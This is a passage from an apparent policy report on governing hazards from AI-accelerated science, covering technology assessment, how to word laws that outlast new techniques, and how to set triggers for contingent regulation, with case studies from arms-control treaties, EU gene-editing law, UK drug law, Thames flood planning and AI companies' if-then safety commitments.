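For foresight, researchers working with the centre searched scientific databases for papers on "active" nanostructures, which change while in use and might therefore be riskier. They found that the number of papers rose sharply in 2006. This count is an indicator in the sense used here, and it cost very little to produce. For engagement, the centre brought together 74 people in six states in 2008 to discuss using technology to enhance human abilities. For integration, a related project placed doctoral students in about twenty laboratories for twelve weeks each, where they asked scientists about their choices as the scientists made them. Erik Fisher, who led the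 project, reported that some laboratories changed their materials, safety practices or experiments as a result.

These results are encouraging, but most of the evidence comes from the people who ran the programmes. Nanotechnology also never produced an emergency that would have tested the programmes. The centre showed that scientists will put up with a persistent questioner in the laboratory and sometimes learn from one, but not that a regulator could act in time on what the questioner heard.

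### Polling experts

A government that needs judgement quickly can use the Delphi method, in which organisers poll experts anonymously over several rounds. The usual aim is a shared forecast, but a policy Delphi is also meant to bring out disagreements. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran one in 2024 on the future of European AI governance (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 people to the first round, which was open for three weeks, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds.

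Eighteen of 22 experts thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Eighteen of 21 considered strong global institutions for AI desirable by 2030, but only six of 22 thought them likely. When asked what would keep the EU's AI Act useful as technology changes, 15 of 18 rated enforcement resources as important, while only nine said the same of regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision.

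They split on more specific matters. Eleven of 19 wanted the EU to regulate computing power and chips, and four were opposed. Seven thought the AI Act's approach of matching rules to risk was likely to last, five thought it unlikely and nine were neutral. In written comments, some worried about harm in the next few years and others about long-term catastrophe.

With so few people, one person changing their mind moves a result by about five percentage points. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, so the panel's strong opposition to self-regulation is not surprising. Ojanen and colleagues did not show participants the full first-round results, so nobody could reconsider a score after seeing everyone else's. The poll is better evidence of what experts disagree about than of who is right. Knowing where experts disagree would still help with a hazard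 like mirror life. If thirty biochemists predicted very different dates for the first mirror ribosome, an assessor could use their reasons to decide which experiments to watch.

### An 18-month report in a faster field

OTA's reports took an average of 18 months by one estimate and 24 months by OTA's own. If research ran ten times faster, 18 months would bring as much change as 15 years at the old pace.

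Suppose that 10% of a report's technical findings go out of date in an ordinary year, and that its authors collect all their evidence at the start. The table shows how much of the findings would be out of date on publication.

| Time to produce the report | Old pace | Five times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 15% | 55% | 79% |
| 3 months | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| 2 months | 2% | 8% | 16% |

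At ten times the old pace, a body would have to publish about every two months to be roughly as current as OTA was. The assumption about evidence overstates the problem, since good authors update their drafts, but the table leaves out the time a legislature takes to respond.

Some parts of a report go out of date more slowly than this. The list of legal gaps changes only when the law does, and the public's values probably shift slowly too. An assessment body could therefore do one long study of the law, the institutions and the options, and revise a short technical supplement every two months. This would work better than OTA's habit of treating each report as finished.

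Experienced staff make it easier to produce good reports quickly. OTA's reviewers found a few reports that were both good and quick. The two they named, on exploring the Moon and Mars and on car fuel economy, had long-serving directors who already knew something about the subject. New project directors often felt lost. A panel on call costs less than permanent staff and can include the best specialist in a narrow field, but it has to start from nothing each time. A sensible arrangement combines permanent staff who know the law and the procedures with specialists they have already vetted and can reach within a day.

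One outside expert urged OTA to resist requests for quick answers because these requests took staff away from long-term problems that nobody else in government was studying. Having separate staff for quick requests and long-term studies would help, if the budget allowed it.

### Access to unpublished work

An assessor who relies on journals will miss some of the most important results. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the details of the cryptographic weaknesses they found in 2026, so nobody could have learned them from a literature review. OTA had the right to information from federal departments, but that would be less useful today, when companies do so much of the relevant research. Its board could also issue subpoenas, though it apparently never did.

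Voluntary access is unreliable. One respondent to the 2024 Delphi complained that AI companies in Britain had promised early access for testing and then not provided it. A legal duty to report certain results in confidence would be more reliable, but companies will resist it unless they trust the assessor with their secrets. Heritage accused OTA of disclosing highly sensitive information in its 1984 missile paper. A body with this kind of access would need cleared staff and secure storage. It would also need to routinely write two versions of a report, one of them public.

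Access also makes independence harder to keep. Assessors may hesitate to criticise a company whose goodwill they need, or may try to please the chair if they depend on a single committee. Several sources of money, a fixed term for the director and Peterson's rule that politicians do not choose the staff would help. It would also be wise to let ordinary members of the legislature ask for help, so that more people notice if somebody tries to close the office.

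### AI tools and the new AI bodies

AI can read far more papers than any scanning team, and it can compare a new technique with thousands of pages of regulations. GAO already uses AI and expects it to shorten parts of its audits. But suppose that reading and writing take up eight months of an 18-month study, while approvals, panels and outside review take the other ten. If AI made the reading and writing ten times faster, the study would still take almost eleven months. Saving more time would require changing the procedure, for instance by having reviewers comment while the study is under way.

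Governments have built new bodies to assess AI itself. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which summarises existing research but does not cover military uses. Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models directly, including how much they could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Its work comes closer to producing indicators than most of OTA's did, because staff can repeat the same test on each new model.

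Such a test measures what a model could help somebody do. It cannot show that a particular laboratory has used a model to make most of a mirror ribosome, or that a company is about to try something risky in orbit. Finding that out requires people who follow developments in biology and spaceflight. Monitoring of this kind is uneven. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has a scientific advisory board, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention have argued for years about whether and how to set one up.

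## Wording rules to fit technologies not yet invented

An assessor can describe a hazard at length, but someone drafting a rule has to describe it in a few lines that a laboratory manager and a judge will interpret the same way. This is difficult even for existing technology, and rules for AI-accelerated science also have to cover techniques that nobody has thought of yet.

### Four ways to describe the same hazard

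A rule can describe what it forbids by technique, class, purpose or outcome. The table shows how each approach might be used against a dangerous engineered microbe.

| The rule describes | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A technique | Nobody may edit a virus's genes to make it spread more easily | Someone produces the same virus without gene editing |
| A class | Nobody may make a mirror bacterium | An equally dangerous organism belongs to a different class |
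| A purpose | Nobody may make a microbe for use as a weapon | Someone makes it for research, or hides the purpose |
| An outcome | No laboratory may let a microbe escape and spread | The authorities learn of the breach after the harm |

Wording nearer the bottom of the table tends to survive more technical change, but makes it harder for a scientist to know beforehand whether an experiment is legal.

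A technology-neutral rule names no particular technique, while an outcome-based rule states the result and leaves the means open. People often treat the two terms as synonyms, but a rule can be one without being the other. A law that makes every laboratory keep engineered microbes behind two airlocks is neutral about how scientists make the microbes, but it isn't outcome-based, because it fixes the means of containment. It becomes a burden when someone invents better containment. A limit on soot from diesel engines is outcome-based, since manufacturers can meet it however they like, but it isn't neutral, because it names one type of engine. It leaves a gap when another type of engine produces the same soot.

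### Banning weapons by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the best-known rule based on purpose. In Article I, states promise never to make or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes (quoted in *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion. To apply it, an official considers the agent's type, quantity and intended use. For example, a vaccine company can justify keeping a few vials of a dangerous virus but not a tonne of it.

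The Biological Weapons Convention, written in the 1970s, does not limit its ban to a list of agents, so it already covers organisms that AI may help design decades from now. A state that built a mirror bacterium as a weapon would violate it. But the convention allows work with peaceful purposes, which would include a scientist building one out of curiosity. This is a large gap, because a well-meant experiment with such an organism could do as much damage as an attack.

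The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same test. Article II defines toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the OPCW, which enforces the convention, confirms that this includes chemicals the treaty does not list. Chlorine is on none of the lists because industry uses so much of it, but OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes its recent use as a weapon.

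The Chemical Weapons Convention has lists, called schedules, of the chemicals that states must declare and inspectors check. According to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), the schedules stayed the same from April 1997 until June 2020, when member states added the novichok nerve agents after a poisoning in Salisbury, England. One proposal described a family of chemicals broad enough to include about 300 billion theoretical molecules. Less than two months after the new schedules took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a related agent that was still not on them.

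Using that agent as a weapon was illegal anyway, because the ban does not depend on the lists. This weakens Canfil's comparison between the flexible Geneva Protocol and the rigid 1993 convention. Members had to amend the convention to bring novichoks under routine checks, but not to ban them as weapons.

Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. Lists are still useful because a chemist can compare a sample with a list, while proving a purpose requires evidence of intent, which a state can hide. The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and a year later set up Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation, as cover for a weapons programme. Many of its sites also made medicines and veterinary products. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the programme's total workforce at about 65,000, yet no senior member defected until 1989.

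The convention has no inspectors to look for such programmes. In the early 1990s its members asked an expert group to find ways to determine whether a state's biological agents had a peaceful justification, according to a United Nations document. Negotiations on an inspection system followed, but they collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Smithson points out that UN inspectors did uncover Iraq's biological weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, despite Iraq's efforts to hide it. That shows inspection can work, but Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept inspectors on terms that few other governments would.

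The chemical convention is better designed because its ban is broad enough to cover new agents, and its lists give inspectors specific chemicals to check without limiting the ban.

### Gene editing under a law from 2001

The European Union's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms regulates them mainly according to how they were made. It covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally. Anyone who wants to release or sell one needs a risk assessment and an authorisation. The directive exempts mutagenesis, which changes an organism's own DNA without adding foreign DNA. When legislators wrote the exemption, mutagenesis mostly meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants.

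In 2012 scientists described CRISPR, a tool for making a chosen change at a chosen place in DNA. A French farmers' union and eight other groups argued in court that plants made with newer forms of mutagenesis should not be exempt from the EU's GMO rules, and in July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed. *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), the court's press release on the judgment, explains that the exemption covers only techniques with a long safety record. The judges reasoned that the new techniques can have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and that they produce new varieties "at a rate out of all proportion" to the older ones. The court treated a faster pace of invention as a reason for oversight in its own right, which could matter for other technologies that AI speeds up.

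The biotech industry had argued that most gene editing differs little from the radiation breeding in use since the 1950s, according to Reuters' *Top EU court* (2018). An edited plant can be genetically identical to one a breeder found after irradiating thousands of seeds, but only the edited plant now needed authorisation. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes a Professor Jansson, who was growing a gene-edited cabbage: "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO."

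The 2001 law covered a technique that scientists described eleven years later, without amendment, which is what people want from an advance rule. But its coverage depended on how a plant was made, which had become a poor guide to how risky the plant was.

The EU took almost eight years to change this. In June 2026 it adopted new rules for plants, announced in the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes them as a move towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once verified. Plants with more complex changes, and those edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, will stay under the GMO rules.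 The new rules will apply two years after they enter into force, so they will take effect in 2028 at the earliest, a decade after the judgment.

Even the new test only approximates risk. The Lenape potato was bred conventionally, yet American growers withdrew it in 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that the reform also leaves out farm animals and microorganisms. The 2001 wording still governs microorganisms, which are likely to pose the worst biological hazards.

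### Drugs defined by what they do

AI-accelerated science might create a problem like the one Britain had with drugs. Chemists slightly altered banned drugs, and shops sold the results legally until officials banned them too. In 2014 European monitors recorded 101 new drugs, about two a week. Even when they could temporarily ban individual drugs, officials could not keep up.

The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 instead criminalised making, importing or supplying any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition includes coffee and beer, so the act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, ordinary food and medicines. While the bill was in Parliament, some churches worried that it might ban incense. Possession for personal use stayed legal outside prisons.

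The act worked mostly against shopkeepers, who were easy to find and had businesses to lose. The Home Office reviewed it in 2018 and found that open sale had largely ended, with more than 300 shops closing or no longer selling the drugs. The share of adults in England and Wales who had used such drugs in the past year fell from 0.7% to 0.4%. But street dealers took over much of the supply, homeless people and prisoners went on using synthetic cannabinoids, and new substances kept appearing. Deaths involving these drugs in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018.

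Proving that a substance was psychoactive was also difficult. The government's drug advisers had warned that only human experience could settle the question, and nobody can ethically give an unknown drug to volunteers for each prosecution. Forensic laboratories instead tested whether a substance acted on certain receptors in a dish. In August 2017, two prosecutions involving nitrous oxide (laughing gas) collapsed because of arguments that it was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading two months later. The government had also accepted advice that "poppers" were outside the act because they affect the brain only indirectly, but a 2018 judgment held that indirect effects count. In 2023, ministers banned nitrous oxide by name under the older drugs law, mainly so that police could act against possession.

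This is a qualified success as a model for regulating hazards from AI-accelerated science. One definition covered hundreds of compounds that nobody had yet made, and it was tolerable because Parliament could list the main harmless uses in a few lines. A ban on every microbe that affects human health would need a far longer list of exemptions.

### Houses that had to keep the rain out

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed local requirements with a national code based on outcomes. Walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, and structural frames had to last at least 50 years. Builders could follow an official example or persuade the council or a private certifier that another design would work just as well. The government hoped this would make building cheaper and encourage new methods.

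During the 1990s many builders put up houses with smooth plaster-like walls, little or no roof overhang and no gap behind the cladding where water could drain. Rain got in, stayed in and rotted the frames. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected (plausible range 22,000 to 89,000) and that the cost would be NZ$11.3 billion. Many of the building companies no longer existed, so owners sued the councils.

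Outcome-based wording was only one cause. A detailed timber standard, revised in 1995, allowed wall frames to use untreated pine, which rots quickly when wet. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the episode in 2003, put much of the blame on weak accountability, because nobody had both the duty and the incentive to check that new designs would work. The country kept its outcome-based code but tightened inspection, began licensing builders and made its official examples more detailed, including a drained gap behind riskier walls.

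A rule about a result that takes ten years to appear is only as good as the prediction someone makes at approval. New Zealand could at least repair its houses when they leaked, but a microbe that spreads through the world's soils might be impossible to remove. Inspectors therefore can't wait to see whether the laboratory met the standard. The rule has to require something they can check in advance, such as a test showing that the organism dies without a nutrient that only the laboratory supplies.

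### What rules and standards cost

Lawyers use "rule" in a narrow sense for a detailed instruction such as "drive no faster than 55 miles an hour", and "standard" for a general one such as "drive safely". In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow treated the choice between them as a question of when to work out what the law requires. A legislature that writes a rule does this once, beforehand. Under a standard, each person has to do it for their own situation, and a court may have to do it again later.

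Suppose a detailed rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 each time. For n cases, the costs are equal when

100 + n = 10 + 5n

which gives n = 22.5. The rule is therefore cheaper from the 23rd case onwards. A case here is any occasion on which someone has to find out what the law requires, and most never reach a court.

When technology changes faster, rules become outdated sooner. The table compares costs over ten years and assumes that a general standard never needs rewriting.

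| Cases a year | Life of each rule | Cost of using rules | Cost of one standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 years | 200 | 510 |
| 10 | 1 year | 1,100 | 510 |
| 100 | 1 year | 2,000 | 5,010 |

If science speeds up but the number of cases a year stays the same, each rule will cover fewer cases before it goes out of date, and rules will no longer be worth the effort of writing. But AI might also produce ten times as many experiments and products. Each rule would then apply to as many people as before, in a shorter time, and rules would again be worth the effort, provided officials can write a new one every year. If writing a rule takes six months, half of that year's cases will be over before it exists.

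AI could also change these costs, though nobody knows whether the cost of writing rules or the cost of applying standards will fall faster. If AI cut the cost of writing a rule from 100 to 30, the rule would break even at five cases. If it instead cut the cost of applying a standard from 5 to 2, the rule would need 90 cases to break even.

Kaplow compares the costs of finding and applying the law, so a drafter also has to consider the harm from mistakes. A laboratory that misjudges "take reasonable care" with a self-spreading organism can't pay for the damage the way a company that misjudges "drive safely" can pay for an accident. For such hazards, someone has to decide what counts as reasonable care before the experiment, even if only three cases arise a year. This doesn't necessarily require a detailed rule, because a licensing body can apply a general standard to each proposal beforehand.

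### From principles to rules

A government can also start with a standard and add detail as it learns. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for the most advanced AI systems. It proposes that governments first require developers to follow broad principles, have regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers do so, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time, though some could be specific from the start.

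Suppose, in Kaplow's terms, that a regulator uses a standard for the first 10 of 100 cases, at a total cost of 60. It learns enough from those cases to reduce the cost of writing the rule from 100 to 50, and applying the rule to the remaining 90 cases costs 90. The total is 200, the same as if it had written the rule at the beginning, but it hasn't had to guess what the rule should contain.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and say that more detailed rules may be better if these are wrong. Some fit AI-accelerated biology well, since its risks are poorly understood, its safety practices are new and its regulators lack expertise. Another assumption is that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, which is plausible for a handful of rich companies with legal departments but much less so for a university laboratory with six students. Small laboratories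 need clear instructions sooner, even if these are cruder. Principles also need close supervision, which New Zealand largely lacked in the 1990s.

### Proxies that stop tracking the risk

Most rules regulate a proxy, something easy to identify that stands in for the thing legislators care about. A speed limit is a proxy for safe driving. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines what happens when the proxy does not match the rule's purpose. The rule can then cover harmless things, miss harmful ones, or both.

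The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 ended up covering almost nothing it was meant to cover. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes and wrote a detailed scheme for buyers of digital recorders to pay royalties to the music industry. But the act's definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Digital tape never became popular at home, and when music companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a court held that the act didn't apply because the player copied files from a computer. The judges recognised that this would leave the law with little effect.

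Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011 with the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

A numerical proxy can fail if it stays fixed while technology improves. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second, because other countries might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed. The government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996, 12,300 million in 1999 and, after three increases in a single year, 85,000 million in 2000. The limit rose 436-fold in nine years, doubling about once a year. At ten times that pace, officials would have to double it about every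 five weeks.

Raising the number didn't solve the problem, because by the late 1990s anyone could link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Regulators could no longer use the measure to identify dangerous buyers, but it stayed in the regulations until 2006. The capability thresholds that governments might use to bring a prepared rule into force have the same problem.

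People also deliberately design around the proxies that rules use. When the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to fall within the limits and sold those instead. The Commerce Department banned the modified chips a year later. AI may help chemists and chip designers find ways around a definition much faster.

The Institute for Law & AI's article recommends using fewer proxies where possible, stating the law's purpose in its text, regularly checking whether each proxy still works, and making proxies quick to update. By the article's own account, there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. But they take little effort to add, and a judge who knows that a law is meant to stop uncontrolled copying of music has at least some basis for applying it to a device the drafters didn't foresee.

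### Objections to neutral wording

The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops argued in 2006 that technology neutrality is in tension with legal certainty. A law has to be abstract to last, but the more abstract it is, the less people can tell what it requires of them. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, forbids access to a computer "without authorization" and mentions no technique. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that, read literally, the Act makes it a crime to share a password with a partner or look at social media at work. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's rules before courts interpreted the wording more narrowly.

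Broad wording can also cover things that legislators never discussed. In 1998 Congress banned any "technology, product, service, device" designed mainly to break the encryption on copyrighted works. One of the law's architects said they had aimed it at "black boxes", physical devices for piracy. Pirates used free software instead, and courts applied the law to computer code and even to links to it. This raised free speech questions that Congress had not expected. The neutral wording succeeded in one sense, because it stopped the same harm when pirates used new means, but Congress had never weighed that harm against the freedom to publish code.

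Paul Ohm, an American law professor, argued against technology-neutral surveillance laws in 2010. If a law lets police monitor telephones, they have to return to the legislature when people move to email, and the public gets another debate. If it lets them monitor "communications", their power grows with every new device without another vote. Ohm therefore thinks it is useful that specific laws tend to become outdated.

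The argument for specific wording is strong for laws that give the state power over people. An outdated surveillance law usually means police can do less until legislators act, whereas an outdated ban on a dangerous organism may let somebody legally make it. Drafters should consider who would be at risk if the wording became outdated, and prefer specific wording for official powers and broader wording for bans on irreversible harm.

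Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, doubts that neutral wording can be future-proof. Drafters can remove the names of techniques, but they still balance benefits and harms as they see them at the time. A new technology may change that balance, so that the old rule still clearly applies but gives the wrong result. A rule against releasing any self-spreading organism might seem obviously right until somebody develops a self-spreading vaccine for wild animals. No wording can settle such cases in advance, so somebody needs the power to reconsider the rule.

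Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects to writing rules for future technologies at all. He thinks new technologies repeatedly provoke fear and then legislation, which protects established companies and replaces long-standing legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". The tape-recorder law supports his view. For most inventions, ordinary law on negligence, fraud and injury may well be enough. But much of that law works by making people pay for harm after they cause it, and no laboratory could pay for the harm a pandemic would do.

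### A checklist and a sample clause

Suppose a legislator proposes this clause:

> No laboratory may use gene editing to create a dangerous microorganism.

A drafter could test it in seven steps.

1. Write down the harm. Here it is the spread of a microbe that nobody could recall.
2. Delete every technique, place and job title that isn't itself part of the harm. "Gene editing" misses a microbe built from chemicals, and "laboratory" misses a garage.
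3. Replace words of judgement with properties that someone can assess before the harm. "Dangerous" could become "able to spread more easily, resist treatment or escape its natural enemies".
4. List the harmless things that the new wording covers. Many standard laboratory bacteria resist an antibiotic, for instance, because biologists use the resistance to see which cells have taken up new DNA.
5. Decide who has to prove what. The state would struggle to prove bad intent, so the applicant should have to show that the work is safe.
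6. Mark each proxy and name someone who can change it without a new law.
7. Try the wording on past cases and invented ones, including some from people paid to find a way round it.

The clause might then read:

> This rule is meant to prevent the spread of microbes that nobody could retrieve. Nobody may, by any method, make or grow a microbe with a new trait that could help it spread, resist treatment or escape its natural enemies without a licence from the regulator. The regulator may not license a microbe on List A, and a microbe on List B needs no licence. The regulator may amend both lists. An applicant must show that the microbe could not survive outside containment, or that the containment will hold. "Microbe" means anything microscopic that can reproduce, alone or in a host.

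| Case | Original clause | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacterium built from chemicals | Missed, since nobody edited a gene | Banned if on List A, otherwise needs a licence |
| Virus selectively bred to spread more easily | Missed | Needs a licence |
| Bacterium edited to make insulin | Covered if someone considers it dangerous | Exempt if on List B |
| Edited virus grown in a garage | Arguably missed | Needs a licence |
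| Mirror ribosome outside a cell | Missed | Missed, because it can't reproduce |

The redraft is longer and gives the regulator a lot of discretion, particularly in interpreting "could help". Scientists with routine projects will complain until List B is reasonably complete, so the regulator should add common laboratory strains to it before the law takes effect. It should also publish its reasons for each later decision. The law still does not cover the mirror ribosome, which leaves research funders to govern it through grant conditions.

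## Setting triggers that bring a rule into force

The licensing clause above would apply from the day it became law. It leaves out mirror ribosomes, and requiring a licence for them today would slow useful research because of a danger that may be many years away. A legislature could instead pass a rule on mirror ribosomes now that takes effect only if research gets close to a living mirror cell. This kind of contingent regulation depends on its trigger, the event or indicator value at which a prepared response must begin.

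A complete trigger has six parts:

1. an indicator of how near the hazard is;
2. a measurer, who collects the data;
3. a threshold, the value at which something has to happen;
4. a decision-maker, who confirms that the indicator has passed the threshold;
5. a response, prepared in enough detail to start quickly;
6. a stand-down, the condition on which the response ends.

People argue most about the threshold, but the measurer and the response have caused at least as much trouble in practice.

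### Flood walls on the Thames

London's flood defences protect about 1.42 million people from a rising sea, and nobody knows how fast it will rise later this century. Building for the worst case now would waste money if the sea rose slowly. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) describes how planners on the Thames dealt with this. They chose indicators, such as the sea level at Southend, and worked out the value of each at which the defences would no longer give enough protection. They used each indicator's rate of change to project when it would reach that value, then subtracted the time needed to plan and build the next set of works. This gave the date by which someone must decide on the works, which the planners moved earlier in case the projection was wrong.

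One indicator is how often the Thames Barrier, a line of gates across the river in east London, has to close. Each closure keeps a high tide out of the city, but engineers need time between closures for maintenance. The 2008 plans assumed a limit of 70 closures a year. The Environment Agency, which is in charge of the plan, used a limit of 50 a year on average in its review *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). The agency also found that the sea at Southend rose by 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year from 1990 onwards.

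The Environment Agency then changed its deadlines, which it lists in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It now has to raise the walls upstream of the barrier by 2050 instead of 2065. It also has to decide by 2040, instead of 2050, how to upgrade or replace the barrier, because planning and approval need more time. The new works are still due in 2070. For the walls downstream, the agency raised its estimate of planning time from 5 years to between 10 and 15. An error that large is a good reason to doubt a ministry that promises to respond to a new hazard within six months.

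The deadlines are fairly easy to change because they are separate from the engineering. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the required wall heights will stay the same even if the deadlines move. The agency checks its indicators every five years and revises the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. Checking every five years is frequent enough for sea-level rise, but a hazard that doubled every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold between two checks.

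Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a planning method now common in work on rising seas, adds an early warning. Officials get ready at a signal and act at a trigger, and both are set below the threshold where serious harm begins. On the New Zealand coast, for example, planners might want to act before storm tides that now come about once a century start coming five times a decade. Such tides are too rare to reveal a trend, so planners can count smaller ones. The signal could be five tides in ten years of a height that now has an 18% chance of occurring in any year, and the trigger could be five of a height that now has a 5% chance. Projections for six sites put the signal in a ten-year period starting around 2030, the trigger around 2043 and the threshold around 2054. But the ranges of projected dates overlap, so the trigger could still come too late. A biosafety regulator could count minor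 laboratory leaks in the same way, because major ones are also too rare to reveal a trend.

### Air pollution rules held in reserve

On the Thames, a trigger only tells officials that it is time to decide, but under the US Clean Air Act a trigger can bring rules into force. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for common pollutants, and a state with an area over a limit must write a plan to meet it by a deadline. Since 1990 the act has required these plans to include contingency measures. If the area misses the deadline or falls behind on the way, the measures take effect "without further action by the State or the Administrator" (the head of the EPA). The state therefore has to draft, consult on and adopt them in advance. The EPA has generally expected them to be fully in operation within 60 days of telling a state that it has failed.

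The indicator for ozone is precise. Officials take each year's fourth-highest daily reading, which is an eight-hour average, and the mean of these readings over three years must not exceed 70 parts per billion. This prevents one unusually hot day from triggering the measures, but it also delays the response. The EPA then has six months after the deadline to decide whether the area has met the limit, and it has often taken longer. States can also ask the EPA to disregard readings affected by events such as wildfires. That is reasonable, since states can't regulate wildfires, but it gives a state near the limit a strong reason to look for events that would excuse its high readings.

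Finding measures to hold in reserve has been harder than defining the trigger. A contingency measure has to be something a state could do now but has chosen not to, and the places with the worst air have often used up their best options. Some states counted measures already in force, until a federal appeals court ruled this out in 2016. In 2021 the same court rejected the EPA's approval of a plan for California's San Joaquin Valley because the plan's one new reserve measure, a tighter rule on paints, would have achieved only a small part of the usual reduction.

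The act also lets a state move some controls into reserve once an area meets the limit, but the state must promise to bring them back if the pollution returns. Alta Charo objected to open-ended research pauses because they had no such provision for ending them.

### Where to set the threshold

A threshold at the level where danger begins is too late, because the indicator keeps rising while people put the response in place. Suppose that danger begins when the indicator reaches X, that the indicator doubles every d months, and that the lead time is L months. In L months it doubles L/d times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). To reach X only when the response is ready, it must start from

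trigger = X ÷ 2^(L/d)

Suppose a rule must be in force by the time an indicator reaches 100, and bringing it into force takes 24 months. If the indicator doubles every 12 months, the trigger needs to be 100 ÷ 2², or 25. If it doubles every four months, the trigger needs to be 100 ÷ 2⁶, or about 1.6. If a government chose 25 because it expected the slower pace, but the indicator doubled every four months, the indicator would pass 100 eight months after the trigger and reach 1,600 by the time the rule was in force.

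| Lead time | Trigger if the indicator doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 25 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 6 months | 71 | 50 | 35 |

An indicator reading of 1.6 may be impossible to tell from noise, and a rule that takes effect so early is hardly conditional. Preparation allows a later trigger. If officials have already written the rule and hired the inspectors, the response takes six months instead of 24, and the trigger in the fastest case rises from 1.6 to 35. Researchers then get another 18 months without the restriction.

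The lead time has to include the wait until the next test, the test itself and any argument over the result. The indicator may also speed up after the trigger. If it doubles in the first 12 months and every four months after that, it will go from 25 to 100 in 16 months, eight months before a 24-month response is ready. Using the fastest plausible doubling time is therefore safer, although it sometimes means acting too early. The formula also assumes a fairly smooth rise, so it gives no protection against a sudden discovery. This is why RAND's researchers did not want governments to wait for more evidence before banning mirror bacteria.

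### False alarms

An early trigger will often go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose 2% of research projects are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) but also 5% of the safe ones (its false positive rate). Out of 1,000 projects, the test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged projects, or about 27%, are dangerous.

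The test is still informative because an alarm raises the chance that a project is dangerous from 2% to 27%. Responding to every alarm makes sense if stopping a dangerous project is worth more than about 3.7 times what a response costs, which is easily true if the project could cause a pandemic. But scientists who see nearly three false alarms for every real one will press the regulator to raise the threshold, and may stop taking alarms seriously.

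A second test of the same quality, applied to the 67 flagged projects, would leave about 16 dangerous ones and two or three safe ones flagged, so about 87% of the remaining alarms would be right. But it would take extra time and raise the number of dangerous projects missed from two to about four. The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, which they won't be if both tests rely on the same theory of what is dangerous. One compromise is to let the first test trigger a minor, reversible measure, such as a two-week hold on the experiment, and to require the second for anything more burdensome.

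### The AI companies' trial

AI companies have run the fullest trial so far of triggers written before the hazard existed. They made if-then commitments, promising that specified safeguards would be in place if their models reached a specified level of ability to help people make biological or chemical weapons.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, set out a detailed design in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The design starts from a "tripwire" capability. In his example, a model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. That person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The company would then have to make sure that determined users could not get such advice from the model, and that terrorists would be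 very unlikely to steal it. A company that could not do this should not release the model or even store it.

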